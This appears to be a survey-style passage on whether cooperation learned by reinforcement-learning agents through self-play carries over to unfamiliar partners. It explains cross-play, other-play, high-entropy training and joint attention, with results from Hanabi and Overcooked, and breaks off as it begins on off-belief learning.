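# Whether cooperation learned by AI agents carries over to unfamiliar partners

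## Self-play and the test with new partners

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent observes its surroundings, takes an action and receives a numerical reward. Over many repetitions, the training makes well-rewarded actions more likely. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents act in one environment, and the reward for an action depends partly on what the others do. Agents that learn together this way can reach near-perfect scores at a cooperative task and then fail with a partner from a different training run, even one that is just as good at the task. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, give the practical example of self-driving cars, which different firms design independently but which have to deal with each other in traffic every day.

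A policy is the rule by which an agent chooses its actions from what it has observed. The return is the total reward collected over one game or episode. In a common-payoff game all players receive the same reward, so none can gain at another's expense. Many of these games also have partial information, meaning that each player sees only part of the situation. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, use the standard formal model of such a game, the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process. There a policy takes everything the agent has seen and done so far and gives a probability for each possible next action. For two agents with policies π₁ and π₂, the expected return is

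J(π₁, π₂) = E[R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …]

where Rₜ is the shared reward at step t, E is the average over all chance events, and γ is a number below 1 that gives later rewards a little less weight.

### The self-play objective

In self-play an agent trains with copies of itself, or with partners that learn alongside it. The training looks for

(π₁\*, π₂\*) = arg max J(π₁, π₂)

or, in words, for the pair of policies that earns the most together. The formula contains no third policy. It gives π₁ no credit for what it would earn with a human or with an agent from another training run, and if several pairs of policies reach the same maximum, it offers no reason to prefer one of them. Training also narrows the agents' experience. As Ni, Stepputtis and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination*, point out, the two policies adapt to each other and jointly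 determine which situations come up, while a newcomer brings about different ones.

Ni and colleagues illustrate the problem with a small signalling game of 16 rounds. In each round, one agent, Alice, sees a number from 1 to 4 and chooses a letter from A to D. Her partner, Bob, sees the letter and guesses the number. A correct guess earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 1, and either agent can bail out of the round for 0. There are 24 ways to match the four numbers to the four letters, and each gives a perfect score of 16 if both agents use it. Suppose one pair has learned 1-A, 2-B, 3-C, 4-D and another pair has swapped B and C. If Alice comes from one pair and Bob from the other, Bob will guess half the numbers wrong, for an expected score of 0. If each agent's code is a random draw from the 24, Bob guesses right only a quarter of the time and the expected score is −8, worse than bailing out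 of every round. The game reveals the true number after each round, so Bob could in principle work out an unfamiliar code. Self-play doesn't reward learning to do that, because the training partner's code stays the same once it is settled.

The best-known successes of self-play came in games such as chess and Go, where this weakness does little harm. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) explains why with two small decision trees. In a game where one side's gain is the other's loss, the agent plans for the worst and expects 3 points, but gets 7 if the human errs. In a common-payoff game, where both players get the same score, the agent assumes the human will choose well and expects 8 points, but the same kind of error leaves them both with 1. An agent's strong play against human opponents is therefore poor evidence of how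 well it will work with a human partner.

### Cross-play

Cross-play measures how well agents cooperate with partners they didn't train with, which the self-play objective leaves out. Researchers repeat the same training several times, each time with a different random seed (the number that starts the program's random choices), and then pair agents from different runs. The table below uses invented scores from three runs of a two-player game with a maximum score of 25. The row shows which run supplied the first player, and the column shows which run supplied the second.

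| | Run A | Run B | Run C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Run A** | 24 | 3 | 6 |
| **Run B** | 5 | 23 | 2 |
| **Run C** | 4 | 4 | 22 |

The diagonal holds the scores of partners that trained together, and their mean, (24 + 23 + 22) / 3 = 23, is the self-play score. The other six cells hold the scores of partners that trained separately, and their mean, (3 + 6 + 5 + 2 + 4 + 4) / 6 = 4, is the cross-play score. The gap between the two scores is 23 − 4 = 19. A and B score 3 when A moves first and 5 when B does, because each run trains one policy for each seat and the two seats can require different behavior. The gap has to be read alongside both scores, because three agents that scored 2 in every cell would have a gap of zero but would be poor partners.

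It is debatable whether an agent trained from a second seed is a good substitute for a real stranger. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Evolving Games* (2025) objects that all the agents in such a test share an architecture, so the tested agent may have implicit knowledge of its partners. It adds a test with 40 agents from four ordinary self-play methods. To check the usual practice, Wolski and colleagues trained 176 policies from 22 variants of one program, which differed in neural network type and training settings, and kept the 11 variants that played competently. Strangers from the same variant scored 4.89 on average and strangers from different variants 4.85, a difference well within the margin of error. This partly answers the objection about architecture. But the experiment covered only one game and one training method, which was designed to avoid arbitrary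 conventions, and Wolski and colleagues leave open whether the finding holds elsewhere. The finding also does not cover play with partners trained by a different algorithm, which Ni and colleagues treat as a separate measurement.

### Zero-shot coordination and ad hoc teamwork

Two lines of research study cooperation without joint training, with different assumptions about the partner. Ad hoc teamwork is the older line. In *Ad Hoc Autonomous Agent Teams*, Stone, Kaminka and colleagues (2010) challenged researchers to build a single agent that could join unknown teammates on a task to which all of them can contribute. They proposed comparing two candidates by drawing a competent team from a pool, removing one member at random and having each candidate take its place. After many trials, the candidate with the higher total score is the better team player. The teammates may be old software that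 nobody can change, or robots from another laboratory. In *A Survey of Ad Hoc Teamwork Research*, Mirsky, Carlucho and colleagues (2022) list three assumptions: the agent could not coordinate with its teammates beforehand, it does not control their policies, and everyone shares an objective, though some may have side goals that do not conflict with it. The agent usually has to learn about its teammates while playing, for instance by matching their moves to types it already knows.

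In zero-shot coordination, as Hu and colleagues describe it, several designers agree on a learning method, apply it separately and then bring their agents together for one game. Each agent can assume that its partner was also trained to succeed with strangers, and neither has time to revise its policy. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) contrasts this with ad hoc teamwork using the idea of a best response, the policy that earns the highest return with a given partner or mix of partners. Ad hoc teamwork means finding a best response to whatever teammates happen to exist, including those ill suited to coordination. Zero-shot coordination prepares all sides at once and can settle on behaviour that no self-play agent would choose.

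A fixed policy can still react to what a partner does. Treutlein and colleagues note that in many games the best zero-shot policies establish a convention during the episode. Researchers also use the term "zero-shot coordination" more loosely than its definitions suggest. Mirsky and colleagues class it as a special case of ad hoc teamwork in which all agents have identical rewards, while Ni and colleagues apply the term to an agent that identifies its partner's style mid-game. Comparing results therefore requires knowing who the partners were and what the agent had seen of them beforehand.

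### Hanabi and Overcooked

Most of the experiments use one of two games. One is Hanabi, a cooperative card game for two to five players, which *The Hanabi Challenge* (Bard, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) proposed as a test for AI. The deck has 50 cards in five colours. Each colour has three 1s, two each of 2, 3 and 4, and one 5. The team tries to build one stack per colour, in order from 1 to 5. Each player holds five cards, or four if there are more than three players, and sees everyone's cards except their own.

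On each turn a player does one of three things:

- Give a hint. The player names a colour or a number and points out all the cards of that kind in a teammate's hand. This uses up one of the team's eight information tokens.
- Discard a card, which recovers a token if the team has fewer than eight, and draw another.
- Play a card. If it is the next in its colour, it goes on the stack. If not, the card is lost and so is one of the team's three lives.

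The game ends when all five stacks are complete, when the third life is gone, or one round after the deck runs out. Each card on a stack is worth a point, for a maximum of 25, but a team that loses its third life scores 0. In their trial with human partners, Hu and colleagues instead let teams keep the points they had made before losing their third life, which makes those scores higher than they would be under the official rule.

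Hints are too scarce to identify every card, so good players use conventions to read more into a hint than its literal content. Bard and colleagues found that one of their trained agents used colour hints to mean that the teammate could probably discard the fourth card, while another used them to show which card to play. They also paired their ten best independently trained agents of one type and a single agent of another type in two-player games. Every agent scored 20 or more with the partner it had trained with, but scores fell sharply with the others, for some agents to almost zero in every pairing. For tests of ad hoc teamwork, they recommend first giving the agent ten recorded games of its future teammates, which a zero-shot test would not allow.

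Overcooked is a simplified version of a video game about running a kitchen. In the version that Carroll and colleagues built, two cooks move around a small grid. They put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps, transfer the soup to a dish and carry it to a serving counter. Each delivery gives both players 20 points, so a score of 200 means ten soups. A game lasts 400 steps. A player can move in four directions, wait, or interact with whatever is in front of it. According to *On the Utility of External Agent Intention Predictor for Human-AI Coordination* (2024), if both players try to enter the same square, neither moves.

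Both players see the whole kitchen, as Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025), in *OvercookedV2*, stress, so there are no hidden cards to signal about. The difficulty lies in timing, movement and the division of work, and it varies among the five standard layouts:

- Cramped Room is so small that the cooks easily block each other.
- Asymmetric Advantages gives each cook a different job at which that cook is quicker.
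- Coordination Ring requires them to travel between opposite corners without getting in each other's way.
- Forced Coordination separates them, so that neither can serve a soup alone.
- Counter Circuit rewards passing onions across a counter instead of carrying them round it.

Scores from different studies often can't be compared. Players in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (2021) cook tomato soup, and *Controllable Complementarity* (2025) awards 1 point per dish over 1,000 steps.

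### Skill, convention and disposition

A high self-play score can come from skill, a shared convention, or a cooperative disposition. Skill is competence at the task, such as finding the quickest way to the pot or tracking which Hanabi cards are gone. A convention is a pattern of behavior that solves a coordination problem only because both partners follow it, and a different pattern would have worked as well. Treutlein and colleagues give the example of two robots on a collision course, which are safe if both swerve right or both swerve left. Separate self-play runs can settle on different sides, so robots from different runs crash half the time. A cooperative disposition is a stable tendency to act for joint benefit with many kinds of partner, even when the agent does worse as a result.

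A team's score in Hanabi can depend heavily on shared conventions. Bard and colleagues tested HatBot, a hand-written program that uses a numerical code to send every teammate a recommended move with a single hint. In five-player games it averaged 22.56 points, against 16.80 for the best learning agent. A teammate who didn't know the code would learn only what the hint literally said, such as which cards were blue. In two-player games, SmartBot, another hand-written program, averaged 22.99 when playing with a copy of itself, and the best learning agent of the main type averaged 22.73 with its own copy. When Bard and colleagues paired the two, SmartBot crashed because the learning agent made moves that SmartBot's rules treated as impossible. Simple repairs led to games with a score of 0.

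Cross-play helps separate skill from convention. An agent that does badly even with its training partner has not mastered the task with any partner tried so far. One that does well with its training partner but badly with equally strong strangers has learned something specific to that partnership. Its poor results with strangers often come from a convention, but they can also come from a lack of practice in situations that only a stranger creates.

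In a common-payoff game, neither the self-play score nor the cross-play score measures how much an agent cares about its partner's reward, because nobody can gain by defecting. Suppose an agent values its own reward plus α times its partner's, so that α is 0 for a selfish agent and 1 for an agent that cares equally about both. Both players receive the same reward r, so the agent's total is r + αr = (1 + α)r. This increases with r whenever α is above −1, so selfish, generous and even mildly spiteful agents rank policies in the same order. In Hanabi, an agent that wastes its partner's hint loses the same points as its partner, so a low cross-play score is not evidence that the agent is unwilling to help.

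*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) observes that problems of trust, deception and commitment arise when interests partly conflict, and recommends research on such mixed-motive games alongside work on games of pure common interest. An agent that scores 24 with every stranger in Hanabi has shown skill and behaviour that others can work with. But Hanabi is a game of pure common interest, so it doesn't test whether the agent would still help a partner when doing so would hurt its own results.

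## Arbitrary conventions and other-play

In 2020, Hu and colleagues proposed other-play, a change to self-play meant to keep separate training runs from settling on clashing conventions. It discourages conventions that a stranger could not have arrived at alone. They explain the idea with a game small enough to solve by hand.

### The lever game

Two players who cannot communicate each pull one of ten levers. If both pull the same lever, they receive its reward, and otherwise they receive nothing. Suppose every lever has a reward of 1. The levers have no numbers or colours that both players know, so neither player can do better than pick at random. They match one time in ten, for an expected reward of 0.1.

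In the next version of the game, one lever gives a reward of 0.9 and the other nine still give 1. The table shows the average reward for each choice with three kinds of partner.

| The agent's choice | With its own training partner | With a self-play agent from another run | With a partner who picks the 0.9 lever |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of the nine levers that pay 1 | 1 | 1/9 ≈ 0.11 | 0 |
| The lever that pays 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 |

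In self-play, two agents that learn together settle by chance on one of the nine levers worth 1. An agent from another run has settled on the same lever only one time in nine, so the average score falls from 1 in training to about 0.11 with a stranger. The 0.9 lever scores less in training, but it is the only lever with that value, so two players who each look for a choice the other can identify will both pick it without having met. When Hu and colleagues ran each method 30 times, the other-play agents scored 0.9 both in training and with strangers, while the self-play agents scored 1 in training and failed with partners from other runs.

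The 0.9 lever is a good choice only if enough partners reason the same way. Suppose a share p of them pick it and the rest each pick one of the other nine at random. The 0.9 lever then earns 0.9p on average and any other lever earns (1 − p)/9, so the 0.9 lever is better when p is above about 11%. If every partner comes from self-play, p is 0 and the agent does best by picking among the nine. Treutlein and colleagues point out that an agent built for ad hoc teamwork with such partners would do this. In their example of robots on a collision course, a robot can slow down instead of swerving left or right. Like choosing the 0.9 lever, slowing down gives up a little but doesn't require guessing which way the other robot usually swerves.

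People often solve such problems with clues from outside the game. The economist Thomas Schelling asked where two friends who had lost each other in New York City would go to meet. Some places have a meaning that both friends know, which helps them choose the same one. Hu and colleagues exclude such clues. Their agents can use only the game's rules and payoffs, and the 0.9 lever stands out because its payoff differs from the others.

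### Symmetries and the other-play objective

A symmetry of a game is a relabelling that leaves the rules unchanged. Hu and colleagues define it as a one-to-one mapping φ of the states, actions and observations onto themselves that satisfies three conditions:

P(φ(s′) | φ(s), φ(a)) = P(s′ | s, a)

R(φ(s′), φ(a), φ(s)) = R(s′, a, s)

O(φ(o) | φ(s), φ(a), i) = O(o | s, a, i)

Here s is the current state, a is the players' joint action, s′ is the next state and o is what player i observes. P gives the probability of each next state, R the reward and O the probability of each observation. Once every name has been translated, the relabelled game has the same transition probabilities, rewards and observation probabilities as the original.

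If a robot is in a square room with its goal in the centre, swapping left and right gives the same task, as long as the actions "move left" and "move right" are swapped too. In the lever game, any shuffle of the nine levers that give a reward of 1 is a symmetry, so there are 9! = 362,880 symmetries. Swapping one of these levers with the 0.9 lever is not a symmetry, because it changes the rewards. In Hanabi, the five colours are interchangeable, which gives 5! = 120 symmetries, but the numbers on the cards are not, because players must build each stack from 1 to 5.

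A symmetry also turns one policy into another. If Alice hints red to tell Bob to play his newest card, swapping red and blue produces a policy in which she hints blue instead. Each version works equally well with a partner who follows it. A policy breaks a symmetry if it treats interchangeable things differently, as both of these policies do with red and blue. Breaking a symmetry can help a pair that trained together, because it gives them more messages to send. But another training run may break the same symmetry differently, in which case partners from the two runs will misread each other's hints.

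Other-play trains each agent with randomly relabelled versions of its partner's policy. Its objective is

π\* = arg max E[J(π₁, φ(π₂))]

where J is the expected return of the pair, as before, and E is now the average over all symmetries φ, each equally likely. In the lever game, take a pair that always pulls one particular lever that pays 1. The random relabelling sends the second player to each of the nine levers equally often, so the pair's self-play value of 1 becomes an other-play value of 1/9. A pair that always pulls the 0.9 lever keeps its 0.9, because no symmetry moves that lever. The ranking of the two policies has reversed.

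### One training episode

Other-play needs no new learning algorithm. It changes what the agents see and how the program carries out their moves. In Hanabi, an episode runs as follows:

1. The program draws a random permutation of the five colours for Alice and a separate one for Bob. Suppose that red cards look blue to Alice and yellow to Bob.
2. It deals the cards and gives each agent an observation in that agent's own colours. The translation covers everything on the table, so a red stack also looks blue to Alice and yellow to Bob.
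3. Alice chooses to hint blue. The program translates this back and points out the red cards in Bob's hand.
4. Bob sees a yellow hint about those cards and chooses his own move, which the program translates in the same way.
5. The game continues with the same two permutations until it ends. The learning algorithm then uses the observations, actions and rewards as it would in self-play.
6. The next episode starts with two new permutations.

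Suppose Alice tries to establish the rule that a blue hint means "play your first card". Bob is equally likely to see her blue as any of the five colours, so a rule tied to one colour matches between them in only a fifth of the episodes and earns little reward. Bob still learns from the hint that these cards share a colour, and which stack on the table has it. Number hints are unchanged. Training therefore rewards the agents for using colour hints to convey facts about the cards, rather than using the choice of colour as a private code.

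### The claim that other-play is the best rule

Hu and colleagues also make a theoretical claim about two designers who build agents separately. Each designer picks a learning rule, a procedure that takes the description of a game and returns a policy. A pair of learning rules is a meta-equilibrium if neither designer can get a higher score by being the only one to switch rules. The claim is that the pair in which both designers use other-play is a meta-equilibrium, and that no other meta-equilibrium gives a higher score.

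If nothing in the description distinguishes red from blue, a learning rule has no basis for selecting a policy that hints red over an otherwise identical one that hints blue. Over many runs it must return all the relabelled versions of a policy equally often, so each designer is in effect choosing a uniform mixture of those versions. Hu and colleagues prove that the other-play value of a policy equals the expected return when both players draw independently from its mixture. The policy with the highest other-play value therefore gives the best mixture the designers can reach, and neither designer gains by being the only one to switch to another.

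This reasoning depends on several conditions. Both designers must use other-play, since the 0.9 lever earns nothing with a self-play agent. They must work from the same set of symmetries. They must also lack common labels, whereas Hanabi players already share the names of the colours. Finally, the original proof assumes, without stating it, that other-play has a single best answer. Treutlein and colleagues identified this assumption and showed that it can fail.

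### Hanabi with separately trained agents

Hu and colleagues tested other-play in two-player Hanabi. Their base method was the Simplified Action Decoder (SAD), a self-play algorithm that held the record for learning agents in Hanabi at the time. They also tested SAD with an auxiliary task, in which the agent has to predict whether each of its own cards is playable, safe to discard or unknown. For each combination they trained 12 models, with three random seeds for each of four network designs. They then paired every model with every other in both seats and ran 10,000 games for each pairing.

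| Method | Self-play | Cross-play | Cross-play without the worst model | Gap between self-play and cross-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 | 3.02 | 21.45 |
| SAD with other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 | 18.28 | 8.61 |
| SAD with the auxiliary task | 24.09 | 17.65 | 21.09 | 6.44 |
| SAD with both | 24.06 | 22.07 | 22.49 | 1.99 |

Agents trained with each of the four methods scored about 24 with their training partners, so the self-play scores did not reveal the differences between the methods. Other-play raised the cross-play score by nearly 13 points and barely lowered the self-play score. The auxiliary task alone raised the cross-play score slightly more, although it involves no relabelling. Hu and colleagues attribute this to the task encouraging agents to act on what they can infer about the cards. Combining the two methods worked best.

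To see why the plain SAD agents failed with each other, Hu and colleagues recorded how often each move followed each hint in 1,000 games. One agent hinted the fifth colour to tell its partner to discard the first card. The agent it scored worst with took the same hint to mean it should play the second card. Such mistakes quickly use up the team's three lives. The best agent with other-play used colour hints mostly to tell its partner to keep a card, or to narrow down a card's identity together with a number hint. Experienced players do not usually play this way, but Hu and colleagues found it easy to follow. In a small trial, people scored higher with an other-play agent than with a self-play one.

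The low score of 2.52 partly reflects the variety of the 12 models. With other-play, the three models with the simplest network cooperated almost perfectly with each other, and scores fell as the networks became more complex. Hu and colleagues also tested a self-play model that SAD's developers had released. It scored 23.99 with itself and 20.99 with models that differed from it only in their random seed. Self-play in Hanabi therefore does not always produce a large gap, and the size of the gap depends on the network, the training settings and which models the experimenter pairs.

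Agents can also score well in cross-play despite having clashing conventions. In another experiment, Hu and colleagues trained two separate groups of four agents, in which each agent practised with the others in its group. Agents from different groups averaged about 20 points together, even though the two groups used colour hints in quite different ways and both broke the symmetry between colours. They scored well because they seldom gave colour hints.

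Yu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity*, found no benefit from other-play in Hanabi. They added it to SAD and to two other self-play methods, independent Q-learning (IQL) and value-decomposition networks (VDN), and trained ten models of each kind for 500 rounds. They also tried the simpler method of replacing a fifth of the partner's moves with random ones in the last 100 rounds. The cross-play scores with models of the same kind were as follows.

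| Base method | Alone | With other-play | With some random partner moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| IQL | 13.55 | 11.93 | 15.72 |
| VDN | 7.70 | 6.11 | 11.38 |
| SAD | 14.12 | 11.35 | 14.70 |

The standard errors are between 0.7 and 1.1 points, so the losses for IQL and VDN could be chance, and so could the small gain for SAD with random partner moves. All three base methods did score lower with other-play, though, and this was also true with partners from different algorithms. One possible reason is that other-play is harder to learn, and 500 rounds may have been too few. The comparison has no self-play scores that would settle this. It does show that the improvement from 2.52 to 15.32 does not carry over to every training set-up. Plain SAD began at 14.12 here, which left less room for improvement.

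Yu and colleagues also measured how often a stranger would have made the same move as an agent's usual partner in the same situation. Across 900 pairings of 30 self-play models, this similarity correlated strongly with the score (0.874 to 0.905). An agent's success with a stranger thus depended heavily on how closely the stranger played like its usual partner.

### Conventions that other-play cannot remove

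Relabelling the colours only prevents agents from treating one colour differently from another. In Hu and colleagues' experiment, the best other-play agent's worst partner used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card". This code treats all colours alike, so relabelling does not disrupt it. A code in which every colour hint means "keep this card" would survive training just as well, and two agents would do badly together if each used a different one of these codes.

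Treutlein and colleagues show in a smaller game that this can happen even when other-play takes every symmetry into account. Two players each choose one of two levers in each of two rounds. They receive 1 if they match and −1 if they do not. After the first round, each sees which lever the other pulled. The levers are interchangeable, so the players have to choose at random in the first round, and they match half the time. If they match, they can coordinate in the second round by both pulling the same lever again or by both switching to the other one. If they do not match, they choose at random again.

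Repeating and switching are equally good under other-play:

- Two players who both follow the "repeat" policy expect 0 in the first round. Half the time they have matched and earn 1 in the second, and otherwise they expect 0 again. Their total is 0.5.
- Two players who both follow the "switch" policy also expect 0.5, by the same calculation.
- If one repeats and the other switches, they lose 1 in the second round whenever they matched in the first. Their total is −0.5.

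If half of all training runs learn to repeat and half learn to switch, agents from different runs average 0 when paired, even though each has found an optimal policy. The random relabelling cannot prevent this because it stays fixed for the whole episode. The problem disappears with ten levers. Players who have matched can still both repeat, but a player who switches must choose among nine other levers, so repeating is the only reliable plan.

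Treutlein and colleagues confirmed this with 320 trained policies, which split about equally between the two solutions. They suggest that the gap of more than 8 points for SAD with other-play in Hanabi may come from the same flaw rather than from incomplete training. The "fifth card" code fits this explanation, but nobody has shown that such codes account for the whole gap.

Treutlein and colleagues' remedy is other-play with tie-breaking. A designer trains several policies, up to 32 in the experiments, scores each with a fixed formula and keeps the one that scores highest. The formula, which in the experiments was a neural network with random weights, assigns the course of a game a number that does not depend on how anyone labels the levers. If all designers use the same formula, they select compatible policies. Cross-play scores in the experiments came close to the theoretical best. The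 researchers prove that this method is optimal for designers who agree on a learning algorithm but share no labels.

They then object that their own solution, an agreed formula with random weights, is itself an arbitrary convention, shared by the designers instead of the agents. Designers who can agree on the formula have already done the kind of advance coordination that zero-shot coordination is meant to do without. Some ways of breaking ties are more natural. For example, a preference for simple behaviour would favour repeating a lever over switching, and separate designers might arrive at that preference on their own.

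In other games, no tie-break is satisfactory. Treutlein and colleagues describe one in which the players again try to match levers over two rounds, and only one of them has an extra, unrelated task in a third round. Because this task makes the players distinguishable, other-play can give them different roles. If they fail to match in the first round, one arbitrarily chosen player moves to the other's lever and the other stays. It would be more sensible for both to choose at random again, but other-play never learns this because random choice earns less than a rule that both players share. Treutlein and colleagues conclude that the formal problem needs to change. In their revised version, designers may share general ideas for a learning algorithm but not code, parameters or random seeds. They acknowledge that the line between a general idea and a detail is vague, and they leave a precise definition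 to later work.

### Finding the symmetries

Other-play needs someone to supply the symmetries it uses. In Hanabi this is easy, since anyone who knows the rules can see that the colours are interchangeable. It is harder in a spatial game. Benintendi, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination*, used OvercookedV2, a version of Overcooked with hidden information, with a layout where one cook sees the recipe and the other has to infer it. Gessler and colleagues had earlier tested other-play on this layout by swapping the two ingredients at random, and reached a cross-play score of 47. Benintendi and colleagues used the same swap but showed each agent a view centred on itself, where the earlier agents had seen their surroundings placed within a map of the whole kitchen. The score rose to 116.8. With the old view, the agents had also formed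 conventions around fixed positions in the kitchen, which swapping ingredients did not prevent.

*Expected Return Symmetries* (2025) proposes learning the relabellings from experience. It uses a broader definition than Hu and colleagues, accepting any relabelling that leaves the expected return of policies unchanged, even if it alters the details of how the game unfolds. Other-play with these learned symmetries did significantly better with strangers than other-play with symmetries that meet the stricter definition. The method searches only for one-to-one relabellings of actions and observations, and its success depends heavily on which policies it learns from. It is also not guaranteed to find all the exact symmetries, and even a complete set would not solve the problem of several incompatible best answers.

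### High entropy instead of relabelling

A much simpler change to self-play can sometimes produce compatible agents without a list of symmetries. Many learning algorithms include an entropy bonus, an incentive to keep the agent's choices random. Entropy measures how evenly a policy spreads its probability over the available actions. It is zero if the agent always takes the same action and highest if all actions are equally likely. The entropy coefficient sets the strength of the bonus. Researchers normally keep it small so that agents explore during training but end up playing decisively.

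Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025), in *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs*, raised the coefficient far above the usual values. After training, they had each agent always take its most probable action, which removed the randomness. They illustrate the effect with a one-round game in which two players each choose one of three actions and share the payoff shown.

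| | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Action 1** | 2 | −2 | 1 |
| **Action 2** | −2 | 2 | 1 |
| **Action 3** | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Ordinary self-play settles on action 1 or action 2 and earns 2. Agents from different runs match half the time and otherwise lose 2, so they average 0. Action 3 always earns 1. A strong entropy bonus keeps the partner's choices close to random during training. With a partner who picks each action a third of the time, actions 1 and 2 each earn an average of (2 − 2 + 1)/3 = 1/3, while action 3 earns 1. Every run therefore gives action 3 the highest probability, and all the agents choose it once the randomness is gone.

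Forkel and colleagues prove a general version of this result. For every game of the kind studied here, there is a threshold for the entropy coefficient above which training leads to the same policy from any starting point, and this policy breaks no symmetry. The proof covers an idealised form of training, with a separate table entry for every situation and exact, continuous improvement. An earlier version of the paper claimed to extend the proof to training with random errors, but they found a mistake in that part and now offer it only as a conjecture. The result also requires that the bonus reward randomness in the current choice only. If it also rewards reaching situations where more random choices will be available, agents can gain by breaking a symmetry to get there, and the result no longer holds.

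The effect was large in Hanabi. Forkel and colleagues trained agents with independent proximal policy optimisation (IPPO), a standard algorithm not specifically designed for play with unfamiliar partners. The lower coefficient was 0.01, and the higher one was 0.05, or 0.08 with five players.

| Players | Self-play, low entropy | Cross-play, low entropy | Self-play, high entropy | Cross-play, high entropy |
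|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 24.51 | 15.45 | 24.48 | 24.45 |
| 3 | 24.76 | 3.57 | 24.48 | 24.28 |
| 4 | 24.59 | 0.31 | 24.34 | 24.10 |
| 5 | 24.09 | 0.32 | 23.32 | 21.27 |

With two players, the cross-play score of 24.45 exceeds the previous best of 24.30, which came from a specialised method related to off-belief learning. With low entropy, the problem is much worse in larger teams, where every member comes from a different run. Networks that could see only their latest observation needed a much higher coefficient to become compatible. Forkel and colleagues suggest that these networks rely on more specialised codes because they cannot use the history of the game to work out what a hint means.

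The results come from only four or five training runs per setting, though the two-player difference between 15.45 and 24.45 is far larger than the reported errors. The partners also shared the same algorithm and nearly the same settings. Agents trained with different coefficients cooperated almost perfectly as long as both coefficients were high and close together, but this is still a narrow range of partners. The comparison with the 22.07 that Hu and colleagues reached is only approximate, since they used another base algorithm and mixed four network designs. Even so, Forkel and colleagues show that a good cross-play score in Hanabi requires neither relabelling nor any other special method. A new method therefore needs to beat ordinary self-play with a well-chosen entropy coefficient, a baseline that earlier comparisons did not include.

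High entropy fails in games where the best plan requires a reliable partner. Forkel and colleagues describe a three-action game in which players earn 3 if both choose action 1 or both choose action 2, 2 if both choose action 3, and 0 otherwise. With a partner who chooses at random, actions 1 and 2 each earn 1 on average and action 3 earns only 2/3. The agents therefore choose action 1 or 2, match only half the time and earn 1.5 on average, although action 3 could have earned them a certain 2. The original lever game has the same structure. With a partner who pulls levers at random, a lever that pays 1 earns 0.1 on average and the 0.9 lever earns 0.09, so high entropy favours the levers that pay 1 over the 0.9 lever, which other-play correctly favours.

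Something similar happened in Yokai, a larger cooperative game, where the gap between self-play and cross-play closed only when the coefficient was too high for the agents to learn to play effectively. In Overcooked, by contrast, the cross-play score in some layouts kept rising up to a coefficient of 0.50. Earlier studies had used 0.1 at most.

### Joint attention

Other-play and high entropy both remove arbitrary conventions, but some games offer no other way to coordinate. With ten identical levers and a single round, an agent that breaks no symmetry can only pick at random. People in this situation would look at each other. Psychologists use the term joint attention for two people focusing on the same object and both knowing that they do. In October 2026, Benintendi and colleagues built a version of joint attention into other-play, in a method called MATE.

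The agents process an image of the game with a network that produces an attention map, which shows how much weight the network gives to each part of the image. MATE adds two things to other-play. At every step, each agent receives its partner's attention map from the previous step, translated into its own relabelled view. During training, an extra objective rewards each agent for attending to the objects that its partner is about to attend to. An object detector locates these objects for the training program, so that agents can't satisfy the objective by both attending to the same patch of empty background.

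Benintendi and colleagues first tried this in a game with five cards. Two agents have seven steps to deliberate, and then each privately picks a card. They earn 1 if they pick the same card and 0 if not, so random choice earns 0.2 on average. Across 48 training runs per method, ordinary self-play agents solved the game with their training partners but scored at chance with strangers. Other-play agents scored at chance with both. High-entropy training also failed with strangers, even with entropy coefficients up to 100,000. MATE agents scored 0.872 with their training partners and 0.823 with strangers, and their attention maps gradually converged on one card before the agents chose.

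This comparison favours MATE by design. The agents can point at cards while they deliberate, but their observations contain only the cards and a signal that marks the final step. Without the shared attention map, an agent learns nothing about its partner's intentions, so no training method could get strangers above chance. Benintendi and colleagues ran more informative tests in which they removed one part of MATE at a time. Agents that received the attention maps but lacked the additional training objective stayed at chance, so a channel between strangers was not enough by itself. Agents that had both but trained without relabelling turned attention into another private code, scoring perfectly with their own partners and at chance with strangers.

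The advantage was smaller in games where agents can watch each other act. In Level-Based Foraging, two agents on a grid have 50 steps to collect eight apples, and they must collect each apple together. MATE scored 0.446 with strangers, against 0.229 for ordinary self-play. In the OvercookedV2 layout with the hidden recipe, it scored 132.2, compared with 116.8 for other-play and 125.3 for high-entropy training. The margin over high-entropy training is well within that method's error of ±14.4 points. The two cooks' fields of view overlapped for only about 262 of the 400 steps, which limited MATE's opportunities to help.

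MATE also requires more of the partner than other-play does. Each agent has to share a map of its network's attention in a form the other can read, and a stranger with a different kind of network may have no attention map to share. Benintendi and colleagues tested MATE only with partners trained by the same method, and they leave open whether people could use or understand the signal.

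## Off-belief learning and the measurement of conventions

Other-play stops agents from giving one colour a private meaning, but codes that treat all colours alike can survive it. Off-belief learning instead controls how agents interpret each other's moves. *Off-Belief Learning* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021) starts from the difference between grounded information and convention. If a Hanabi player points out a green card, the partner has grounded information that the card is green, because the rules guarantee it. If the two have agreed to give colour hints only for playable cards, the partner also learns by convention that the card is playable. A stranger who gives the same hint may not mean that the card is playable. Grounded play relies only on what the rules guarantee.

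### Treating past moves as random

Hanabi players have to estimate which cards they hold. Researchers call this estimate a belief. It gives a probability for each possible hand, and it depends on how the player thinks the partner chooses hints. Suppose Alice hints green about one of Bob's cards, and 30% of the green cards he could be holding are playable. If Alice gives this hint 90% of the time when the card is playable and 10% of the time when it is not, the probability that it is playable rises to

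(0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1) ≈ 79%

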